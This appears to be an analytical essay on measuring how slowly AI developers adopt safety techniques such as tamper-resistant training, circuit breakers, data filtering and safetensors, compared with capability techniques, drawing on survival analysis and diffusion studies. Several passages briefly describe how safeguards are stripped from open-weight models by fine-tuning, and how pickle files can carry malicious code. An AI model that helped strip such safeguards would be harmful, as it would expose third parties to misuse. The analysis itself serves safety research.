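Suppose a sample contains five techniques. Developers adopted one 6 months after publication and another after 16 months. Nobody had adopted the other three when observation ended, which was 18, 24 and 30 months after their respective publication dates.

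The average lag of the adopted techniques is (6 + 16) ÷ 2 = 11 months, but this leaves out three of the five techniques, which developers had not adopted by the end of the observation period. Counting those three as adopted on the last day raises the average to 18.8 months. That is still too low, because their true lags are longer and developers may never adopt them.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use for survival times, handles the unfinished cases properly. At each adoption it multiplies the share still unadopted by the fraction of techniques that got past that point:

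S(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all adoption times up to t,

where dᵢ is the number of techniques adopted at that time and nᵢ is the number that were unadopted and still under observation just before it.

| Month | What happens | Under observation just before | Share still unadopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | One technique adopted | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 16 | One technique adopted | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
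| 18 | Observation of one ends | 3 | 60% |
| 24 | Observation of one ends | 2 | 60% |
| 30 | Observation of the last ends | 1 | 60% |

The curve stays at 60% from month 16 onwards. The median lag is the time by which half the techniques have been adopted, and it can't be calculated yet because the curve never falls to 50%. If a median exists, it is longer than 30 months.

With these numbers, simple counting would also have given 60%. The method is more useful when techniques differ in age. If we add a sixth technique, published only 14 months ago and not yet adopted, it counts as one of six at month 6, so the share not yet adopted is 5/6, or 83.3%. By month 16 it has left the calculation and four techniques remain, so the adoption that month lowers the share by a quarter, to 62.5%. Simple counting would have given 67%, because it treats the new technique as a failure without accounting for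 its having been observed for only 14 months.

Curves also separate two claims in the hypothesis, that safety techniques take years to be adopted and that developers never adopt them. The curve keeps falling slowly if techniques are adopted late, but levels off if most are never adopted. An average can hide this difference even when it is extreme. If developers adopted only two techniques out of twenty, again at 6 and 16 months, the average for adopted techniques would still be 11 months, with 90% of the sample unadopted.

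Five techniques are far too few to conclude anything. The 95% range around that 60% runs from about 15% to 95%. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula gives the number of adoptions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference as about

31.4 / (ln r)²,

where r is how many times faster developers adopt one group than the other in any given month. A twofold difference needs about 65 adoptions. If developers adopt one technique in five during the study, that means a sample of roughly 325 techniques. A threefold difference needs only about 26 adoptions, or 130 techniques. Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat every adoption as a separate decision, and many developers copied several of LLaMA's components at once.

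### Hybrid corn and the starting date

Economists met the same problem with seeds. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied why American farmers took up hybrid seed at such different times, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the data for each state and district. A common way to write such a curve is

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt)),

where P is the share of land planted with hybrids. K is the ceiling, or the share that farmers eventually reach, b is the speed and a sets the starting date. With b at 1, the share goes from 12% to 88% of the ceiling in four years. With b at 0.5 it takes eight.

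In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), Griliches treated an area as having started when hybrids covered 10% of its corn land. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia not until after 1948. Much of the delay was due to a lack of suitable hybrids rather than southern farmers' slowness to adopt them. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s.

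Developers could use GQA, a capability technique, as soon as its preprint came out, but TAR, a safety technique, was never ready for a commercial model. A fair study should therefore report two lags, one from publication and one from the first outside test showing that the technique works without unacceptable drawbacks. The second lag hasn't begun for TAR. Measuring it this way would spare developers blame for ignoring TAR but wouldn't make anyone safer, so the second lag shouldn't replace the first.

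Griliches checked his starting dates against the years in which hybrids first clearly outyielded older varieties in state trials and other records. The two orderings matched closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93. For safety techniques, the closest equivalent to the state trials as an outside measure of readiness would be repeated independent tests such as TamperBench, but these are recent and cover few methods.

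The ceilings differed too. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but had settled at 30–60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where they were often unprofitable. A technique that stops at 40% of releases may likewise have reached everyone who benefits from it. The curve alone can't show whether it has, because its only input is time. Griliches later wrote that he wasn't entirely happy with this and had also tried a version in which the speed of adoption depended directly on profit.

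Economists have since applied similar ideas to whole countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies and found an average lag of 45 years after invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. It inferred each starting date from how use grew afterward, which helps when nobody recorded the first adopter. Because the technologies were all successes, such as railways and telephones, the study can show which countries were late but not how often an invention fails everywhere.

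### Seventeen years in medicine

Medical researchers often say that new evidence takes 17 years to reach patients. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that three had arrived at 17 years by measuring different parts of the process. One of the three had added up durations from separate studies of different stages, and its total could be as high as 23 years after allowing for the range in just one stage. Only one study in the review used implementation in practice as its end point.

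*From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (2020) reports that the 17-year figure came into wide use after that review appeared, although the review had concluded that the studies used different end points and methods. A single average lag for safety techniques would probably be repeated just as widely, whatever warnings came with it.

Several of the medical studies also worked backwards from successes. One took research articles with more than a thousand citations and traced each discovery to its first description, typically 24 years earlier. Such a sample excludes discoveries that led nowhere, just as Barnett's catalogue could include RMSNorm but not Fixup.

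A better precedent in the same review is a study by Stern and Simes. They started with research projects that an Australian hospital's ethics committee had approved between 1979 and 1981, before anyone knew how the projects would turn out. They followed the projects until 1992 and recorded how long each took to publish its first results. The reported range was 3.9 to 5.7 years for projects with positive results. For those with negative or inconclusive results, it began at 6.9 years and had no upper end, presumably because so many were still unpublished. If Stern and Simes had started from published papers, they would have missed the unpublished projects.

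AI developers keep no list of the techniques they intend to try, unlike ethics committees, which keep lists of planned research. A study of language models can therefore start only once techniques are published, and by then most of the methods that failed their inventors' own tests have been dropped.

Examples from medicine also suggest that faster adoption isn't always better. A review of the evidence on clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks took six years to lead to a standard recommendation. Meanwhile, doctors widely gave lidocaine as a preventive for 25 years without evidence that it worked. Muon's early adoption is a milder case of adopting a technique before there is strong evidence for it.

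### Counting citations

Citations are easy to collect, and Zhai and colleagues used them to trace how algorithms spread. Their selection rule has the same bias, because it included only algorithms with enough citations to reveal a typical path and so excluded unpopular ones.

Trişović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, measured how often scientific papers that cite a language model also use it, based on 62 models and 108,514 citing papers. An AI classifier used the sentences around each citation to label the model as used or only mentioned. It identified use in only 22,504 papers, about 21%. The classifier missed many cases, detecting only 57.6% of the sentences that described use, but even a generous correction would leave a large share of citations that don't reflect use.

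Trišović found that a model's use in science rises, peaks and then declines, and that newer models peak sooner. Trišović's estimates left out models that were censored, meaning their use was still rising and had not yet peaked. At most five of the 62 models were missing for this or similar reasons, so the omission probably changed little. In a study of safety techniques, most of the sample might be censored, and leaving those cases out would discard the main result.

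### Weighting releases by use

A count of releases gives an obscure model the same weight as one that millions of people run. Weighting releases by downloads can correct for this. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) assembled Hugging Face's weekly download records from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. The weighted adoption rate is the downloads of the releases that use a technique divided by the downloads of all the releases on the list. If three releases out of ten use it and account for 80% of downloads, the plain rate is 30% and the weighted rate is 80%. Both are worth reporting, since the plain rate describes developers' choices and the weighted rate is closer to what people run.

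The raw download counts need cleaning first, because automated software inflates the figures for old models even though Hugging Face counted at most one download per user, per model, per day. For example, the testing system for vLLM, a popular program for running language models, regularly downloads Meta's small OPT model from 2022, which hardly anyone seems to use. The main analysis in *Economies of Open Intelligence* therefore counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. This filter is sensible for measuring popularity, but it would hide people who still rely on an older model, with whatever safeguards it has.

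Even clean download counts don't measure how heavily people use a model, and they leave out copies downloaded from other sites. The study therefore treats downloads as a proxy for attention and reuse, not as a measure of deployment.

In some of its analyses, the study counts a download of a fine-tuned or compressed model as a download of the original. This works well for GQA, which fine-tuned copies normally inherit, but it can badly overstate the use of refusal training. If someone fine-tunes a model to stop it refusing and the result becomes popular, each download would count as use of a model with refusal training. Researchers would have to weight architectural techniques by the downloads of the whole model family, but weight safeguards by the downloads of each copy that still has them. They would need to test the popular copies to find out which ones do.

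The same dataset could supply the list of releases. It has detailed labels for 2,875 models, covering every model that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in any of 265 weeks. A researcher would have to remove the image, speech and classification models. An expert rechecked about a tenth of the labels and found every category at least 90% accurate. Model architecture had the lowest accuracy, so a researcher would need to treat those labels with caution, even though architecture is supposed to be easy to identify.

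### Where the design breaks down

For safety techniques, researchers can carry out most of this plan. They can sample and date the papers, list the releases and draw the curves. But they cannot reliably record which releases use a technique, because developers may use it without reporting it.

Censoring doesn't solve this, because it applies only to techniques that observers know to be unadopted. The error can be large in a small sample. In the example with five techniques, suppose a developer had secretly adopted one of the three counted as unadopted at month 12. The share still unadopted would then fall to 80% at month 6, 60% at month 12 and 40% at month 16. The median would change from "not reached in 30 months" to 16 months.

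Tests on downloaded weights can reveal refusals and working tamper resistance, but not who runs a safety classifier. Data filtering is the hardest technique to detect, since a small model may know little about hazardous biology even without it. Documents that could show whether the data was filtered are also becoming scarcer. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, models that disclose available training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. A study that assumed developers filter data only when they say so could find filtering in decline while its use was growing.

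Coders should therefore have a third option, "unknown", alongside "adopted" and "not adopted". The researchers can draw each curve twice, once counting every unknown case as an adoption and once counting none. If safety techniques are slower in both versions, the conclusion doesn't depend on what developers left out of their reports. If the two versions of a curve lie far apart, as they probably would for data filtering, the study has measured disclosure more than adoption.

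Capability techniques could help to estimate how much developers leave out of their technical reports. A researcher could record which models use GQA, RMSNorm and SwiGLU from the reports alone, then check the configuration files and count the adoptions that the reports omit. DeepSeek-V3 would add two omissions to the count if its report doesn't mention RMSNorm or SwiGLU, as Barnett's catalogue suggests. The resulting omission rate wouldn't apply exactly to safety techniques, because developers may have different reasons for not reporting safeguards. Using it would still be better than assuming that developers report everything they do, which is implicit in a plain count of mentions.

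## Competing explanations of the difference

If safety techniques turn out to spread more slowly than capability techniques, the lags alone won't explain why. Some researchers point to weak incentives, and others to safety methods that don't work well enough yet. Software defaults, users' preferences and the law may also matter.

A simple condition shows how these explanations fit together. Suppose a technique brings a total benefit B to everyone it affects, the developer receives a share s of that benefit, and using the technique costs the developer C. A developer that considers only its own interests will adopt the technique if

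s × B > C.

In an example with invented numbers, a defence would prevent $10 million of harm but cost the developer $1 million in lost customers. The developer would have borne 5% of that harm through lawsuits and bad publicity, so the defence would save it only $0.5 million. It therefore leaves the defence out. It would include the defence if a new law raised its share of the harm above 10%, if a better method prevented more than $20 million of harm, or if the cost fell below $0.5 million. The incentives, the method and the cost are each a valid explanation for the omission.

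### Weak incentives

Casper and colleagues write that private companies have "currently limited" incentives to research and develop strong safeguards for open-weight models. They add that academics face a similar problem, because the work is risky and any safeguard will resist only some kinds of tampering.

Grouped-query attention (GQA) makes a model cheaper to run. When the model is open-weight, much of the saving goes to other people who run it, but the developer still gains because cheaper models attract users. Tamper-resistant training mainly protects people who may never use the model, and few users would choose a model for that protection.

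Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which came out of alignment research, provides some of the best evidence that incentives explain the difference. Developers took about six months longer to use it for safety than for usefulness, although the formula and software were the same. But incentives aren't the only possible reason, since Zephyr's developers said suitable safety data was harder to produce.

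Refusal training spread in little more than a year, which seems to count against the incentive explanation. But businesses probably want chatbots that don't embarrass them, which would make refusals profitable. The explanation becomes impossible to refute, however, if we judge whether a safety technique is profitable by whether it spread. Anyone who relies on it should say in advance which techniques will be profitable.

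SwiGLU is harder to explain. It improved models with almost no extra compute and anyone could use it, yet it took 36 months to reach LLaMA. Developers can evidently be slow to adopt a technique that would benefit them, perhaps because they tend to copy the last successful design.

### Unready methods

Other evidence suggests that developers had good reason to wait. The UK AI Security Institute says people can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Casper and colleagues note that even an attack needing thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Even a developer that cared a lot about misuse would be making a poor trade if it accepted a weaker model for so little protection.

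The institute is more positive about filtering hazardous text from the training data, which it counts among the most important techniques for open-weight models. It reports that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have said they investigated filtering some harmful content from pretraining data. Developers have thus shown more interest in the method with better results, as this explanation predicts. However, the public doesn't know how the companies filtered the data or how well it worked.

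Developers don't always wait for proof, though. They used Muon early, and they use refusal training even though it has never been robust. Circuit breakers were good enough to try against harmful prompts in June 2024, but Casper's team found no mention of them for any of the ten model families it reviewed.

Weak incentives may also explain why the methods aren't ready. If companies had as much to gain from tamper resistance as from faster attention, they would presumably have spent more on it, and it might work better by now. But Casper and colleagues raise the possibility that training after pretraining can't fully remove some kinds of knowledge, in which case even a motivated company would fail with that approach.

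### Safetensors, a protection that also saves time

The safetensors file format is useful for testing these explanations because it is a security measure that also benefits whoever adopts it. It differs from the safety techniques discussed so far in that it protects people's computers from malicious model files and doesn't affect what a model writes.

Many developers used to share weights in Python's pickle format, which stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. These instructions can import and run functions, so an attacker can hide instructions in a model file that, for example, delete the files of anyone who loads it. Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025).

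Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file starts with an 8-byte number giving the length of the header, then the header, which lists the name, number type and position of each array of weights, followed by the weights. Software can read the file without running any instructions from it, and can load just the arrays it needs. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports a speed-up of around 100 times on an ordinary processor, though EleutherAI was one of the format's backers. The outside audit, by the security firm Trail of Bits, found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code.

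*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) traced how the safetensors format spread through 1,032 Hugging Face repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) that were older than the format and had changed in 2024. The first adoptions came six days after the format's release, when one person added safetensors files to GPT-2 and another well-known model. That person had contributed to safetensors, so the six-day lag doesn't show how fast outsiders reacted.

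Hugging Face also contributed to most later adoptions. The company offered a tool that converted a model to safetensors and sent the repository's owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner could accept or ignore. In the sample, 95.7% of the 418 updates that added safetensors files came from owners accepting one of these requests. Across the site, the tool had sent requests to 35,094 repositories, and owners had accepted 13.9% of the requests and left 83.5% open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

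An open request isn't necessarily a rejection, because anyone could ask the tool to convert someone else's model, and some owners may never have looked. Others had doubts, and in the 27 requests that Casey and colleagues found with at least two human comments, a major concern was checking that the converted model still worked properly. Some developers reported files that wouldn't load or models that performed worse.

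The study's figures imply that about 399 of the 1,032 repositories, or 39%, had accepted a conversion by August 2024. This probably overstates adoption among old repositories, because the sample included only repositories that changed in 2024, and accepting a conversion that year was a change.

Of the repositories that converted, 98.7% also kept their old files, which older software may need. Keeping both gives users the faster format but leaves the dangerous one available. One developer wrote that the main attraction was faster loading, not protection. Casey and colleagues conclude that security and efficiency together may be attracting developers. This is plausible, but they could not test how widely developers would have adopted the format if it were no faster.

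### Old files and new models

Estimates of how far safetensors has replaced pickle vary widely. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that 80% of open models used pickle in 2023. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found them in only 9.3%. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 6.6% of models had adopted safetensors. That figure probably covers an older or much broader set of models.

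Both studies looked at repositories with at least about a thousand downloads a month, but the 44.9% from Kellas and colleagues includes old repositories, while the 9.3% from Qin and colleagues covers only those created between July 2025 and June 2026. The gap therefore doesn't mean that pickle nearly disappeared in a year. Owners rarely delete old files, so pickle will keep showing up in counts that include old repositories long after most developers have stopped using it. The 9.3% is the better guide to what developers do now, and it fits the claim in *CryptoTensors* (2025) that many leading language models now come in safetensors by default.

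Download counts can mislead in the same way. Repositories containing pickle files had 2.1 billion downloads a month by March 2025, up from 500 million two years earlier. But 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion came from repositories that also had safetensors files, and much of the software in use would have loaded the safer file.

Software defaults probably did a lot to change developers' habits. Hugging Face's Transformers library at first preferred safetensors files only when loading models. In November 2023, about 13 months after the format's release, version 4.35 also made safetensors the default format for saving them, according to release notes reproduced by PyUp. Casey and colleagues found that most safetensors files developers added without the conversion tool appeared after that month. The timing suggests that the new default contributed, but doesn't prove it.

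### A protection without the extra speed

PyTorch, the library that many developers use to save and load weights, introduced another defence against malicious files in late 2022. Its restricted loader lets a pickle file call only functions on an approved list. This protects the same people from the same attack as safetensors but, unlike safetensors, doesn't make loading faster.

The restricted loader became PyTorch's default only about two years later. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% had at least one model the loader would block. Some library maintainers turned the protection off because users wanted their models to work. The maintainers of flair, a text-analysis library, did so because its models needed functions the loader didn't allow.

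This comparison supports the idea that a security measure spreads faster when it also saves adopters time. It doesn't isolate the effect of the time saved, because the restricted loader also stopped some harmless models from loading. Hugging Face also had unusual control over how safetensors spread, since it ran the website, the main library and the conversion tool. By April 2026 safetensors had joined the PyTorch Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project to Secure AI Model* (2026) promoted safetensors for both security and speed.

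Safetensors also protects the person who downloads the model, which gives that person a reason to want it, whereas tamper-resistant training protects other people from the downloader. The success of safetensors is therefore good evidence that security can spread when it benefits the people using it, but weak evidence that developers would adopt tamper resistance if it also came with a small gain in speed.

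### Measuring the benefit

A developer can measure the effect of FlashAttention in an afternoon by timing the same training step with and without it. No similar test exists for a reduction in misuse. Suppose a model would normally contribute to four serious incidents a year and a defence halves that number. Even without the defence, the chance of seeing two or fewer incidents in a year is

e⁻⁴ × (1 + 4 + 8) ≈ 24%,

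if incidents happen independently. One quiet year would therefore be poor evidence that the defence worked. In practice nobody could even count the incidents reliably, because developers can't monitor how people use downloaded weights.

Laboratory tests are a partial substitute. Casper and colleagues point out that tamper resistance has no standard test, and that different researchers measure an attack by the training steps, text, computing power or effort it requires. A defence that holds against one attack may fail against another. The team worries that poor tests could encourage developers to add superficial safeguards that score well.

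Refusals are much easier to test, at least for plainly harmful requests, and refusal training spread sooner than defences that are harder to measure. But SwiGLU was also easy to test. Narang and colleagues, a team that included its inventor, had measured its benefit by February 2021, two years before the release of LLaMA, which used it. Easy measurement seems to help a technique spread without ensuring that developers act on the result.

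### What users and governments want

Some safeguards make a model less useful. The drop in general knowledge that came with TAR would deter most commercial developers. But loss of ability can't explain why developers neglected circuit breakers, which reduced ability very little, though they increased refusals of harmless requests.

Many people choose open-weight models because they can modify them. The thousands of models that people have fine-tuned to remove safeguards are evidence of this demand, and a developer might lose those users by making its safeguards permanent. This would explain why refusal training and safety classifiers, which users can remove, have spread further than tamper-resistant training. The explanation is hard to test because no tamper-resistant method works well enough yet. Developers may have rejected TAR, one such method, for that reason, without considering whether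 users would object to its purpose.

Legal pressure was weak while most of these techniques were new. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reviewed the rules in force in July 2025. The European Union's new code of practice advised developers to take core safety measures before release, but it was voluntary. The United States had no enforceable rules specifically for open-weight models, and the United Kingdom had no targeted framework. The paper also notes that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

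China's rules covered both open and closed models, but focused on areas such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights. If law affects which safety techniques developers use, Chinese developers should have put more work into controlling answers than into making models resist tampering. DeepSeek-R1 fits that prediction, because its report describes safety training that made it decline some factual questions in Chinese but doesn't mention tamper resistance. However, American developers, who had no such law, also trained their models to refuse and mostly left out tamper resistance.

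Public pressure can work only on practices that outsiders can see or developers disclose. FlashAttention spread even though it left no obvious trace in a model's weights, so developers evidently didn't need outside scrutiny to adopt a technique that saved them money. They may need it more to adopt a defence that benefits other people.

### The cases compared

The table sets seven cases against five of the explanations. The entries are judgements, and some could reasonably be different.

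| Case | What happened | Pays the adopter | Works as intended | Easy to check | Little loss of usefulness | Library default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Reached open models in 7 to 12 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, later |
| DPO, for usefulness | 5 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SwiGLU | 36 months to LLaMA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safetensors | Default for saving in Transformers after 13 months | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
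| Refusal training | 12 to 15 months | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Circuit breakers | No mention by ten leading developers | A little | Against some prompts | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Tamper-resistant training | No use found in leading models | Hardly | No | No | No | No |

Tamper-resistant training is the most common example in arguments about slow safety adoption, but it scores poorly in every column. Its absence from leading models therefore fits all five explanations and doesn't help distinguish between them.

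DPO and SwiGLU have the same entries in all five columns, yet DPO took five months to enter an open-weight model and SwiGLU took 36. The most likely reason is that they are used at different stages of training. A team can try DPO on somebody else's finished base model in a few hours, but has to choose SwiGLU before pretraining a new one. The two differ by 31 months even though both are capability techniques, so a comparison of capability and safety techniques that ignored the stage of training could easily mistake its effect for neglect of safety.

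Circuit breakers are a better test of incentives because they need little compute and, like DPO, can be added after pretraining. If developers have ignored them, the reason may be that developers gain little from using them, or that there are doubts about their robustness. But the documents in Casper's review cover at most about 14 months after the method's publication, and SwiGLU took about three years to reach LLaMA.

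Data filtering could soon provide a stronger test. The method in *Deep Ignorance* held up well in its developers' own experiments. If the main obstacle was that methods weren't ready, similar filters should become common in models whose pretraining began after August 2025. They should remain rare if the main obstacle was incentives, unless laws or customers start to demand them. Researchers will be able to tell which happened only if model developers describe their filters in enough detail.
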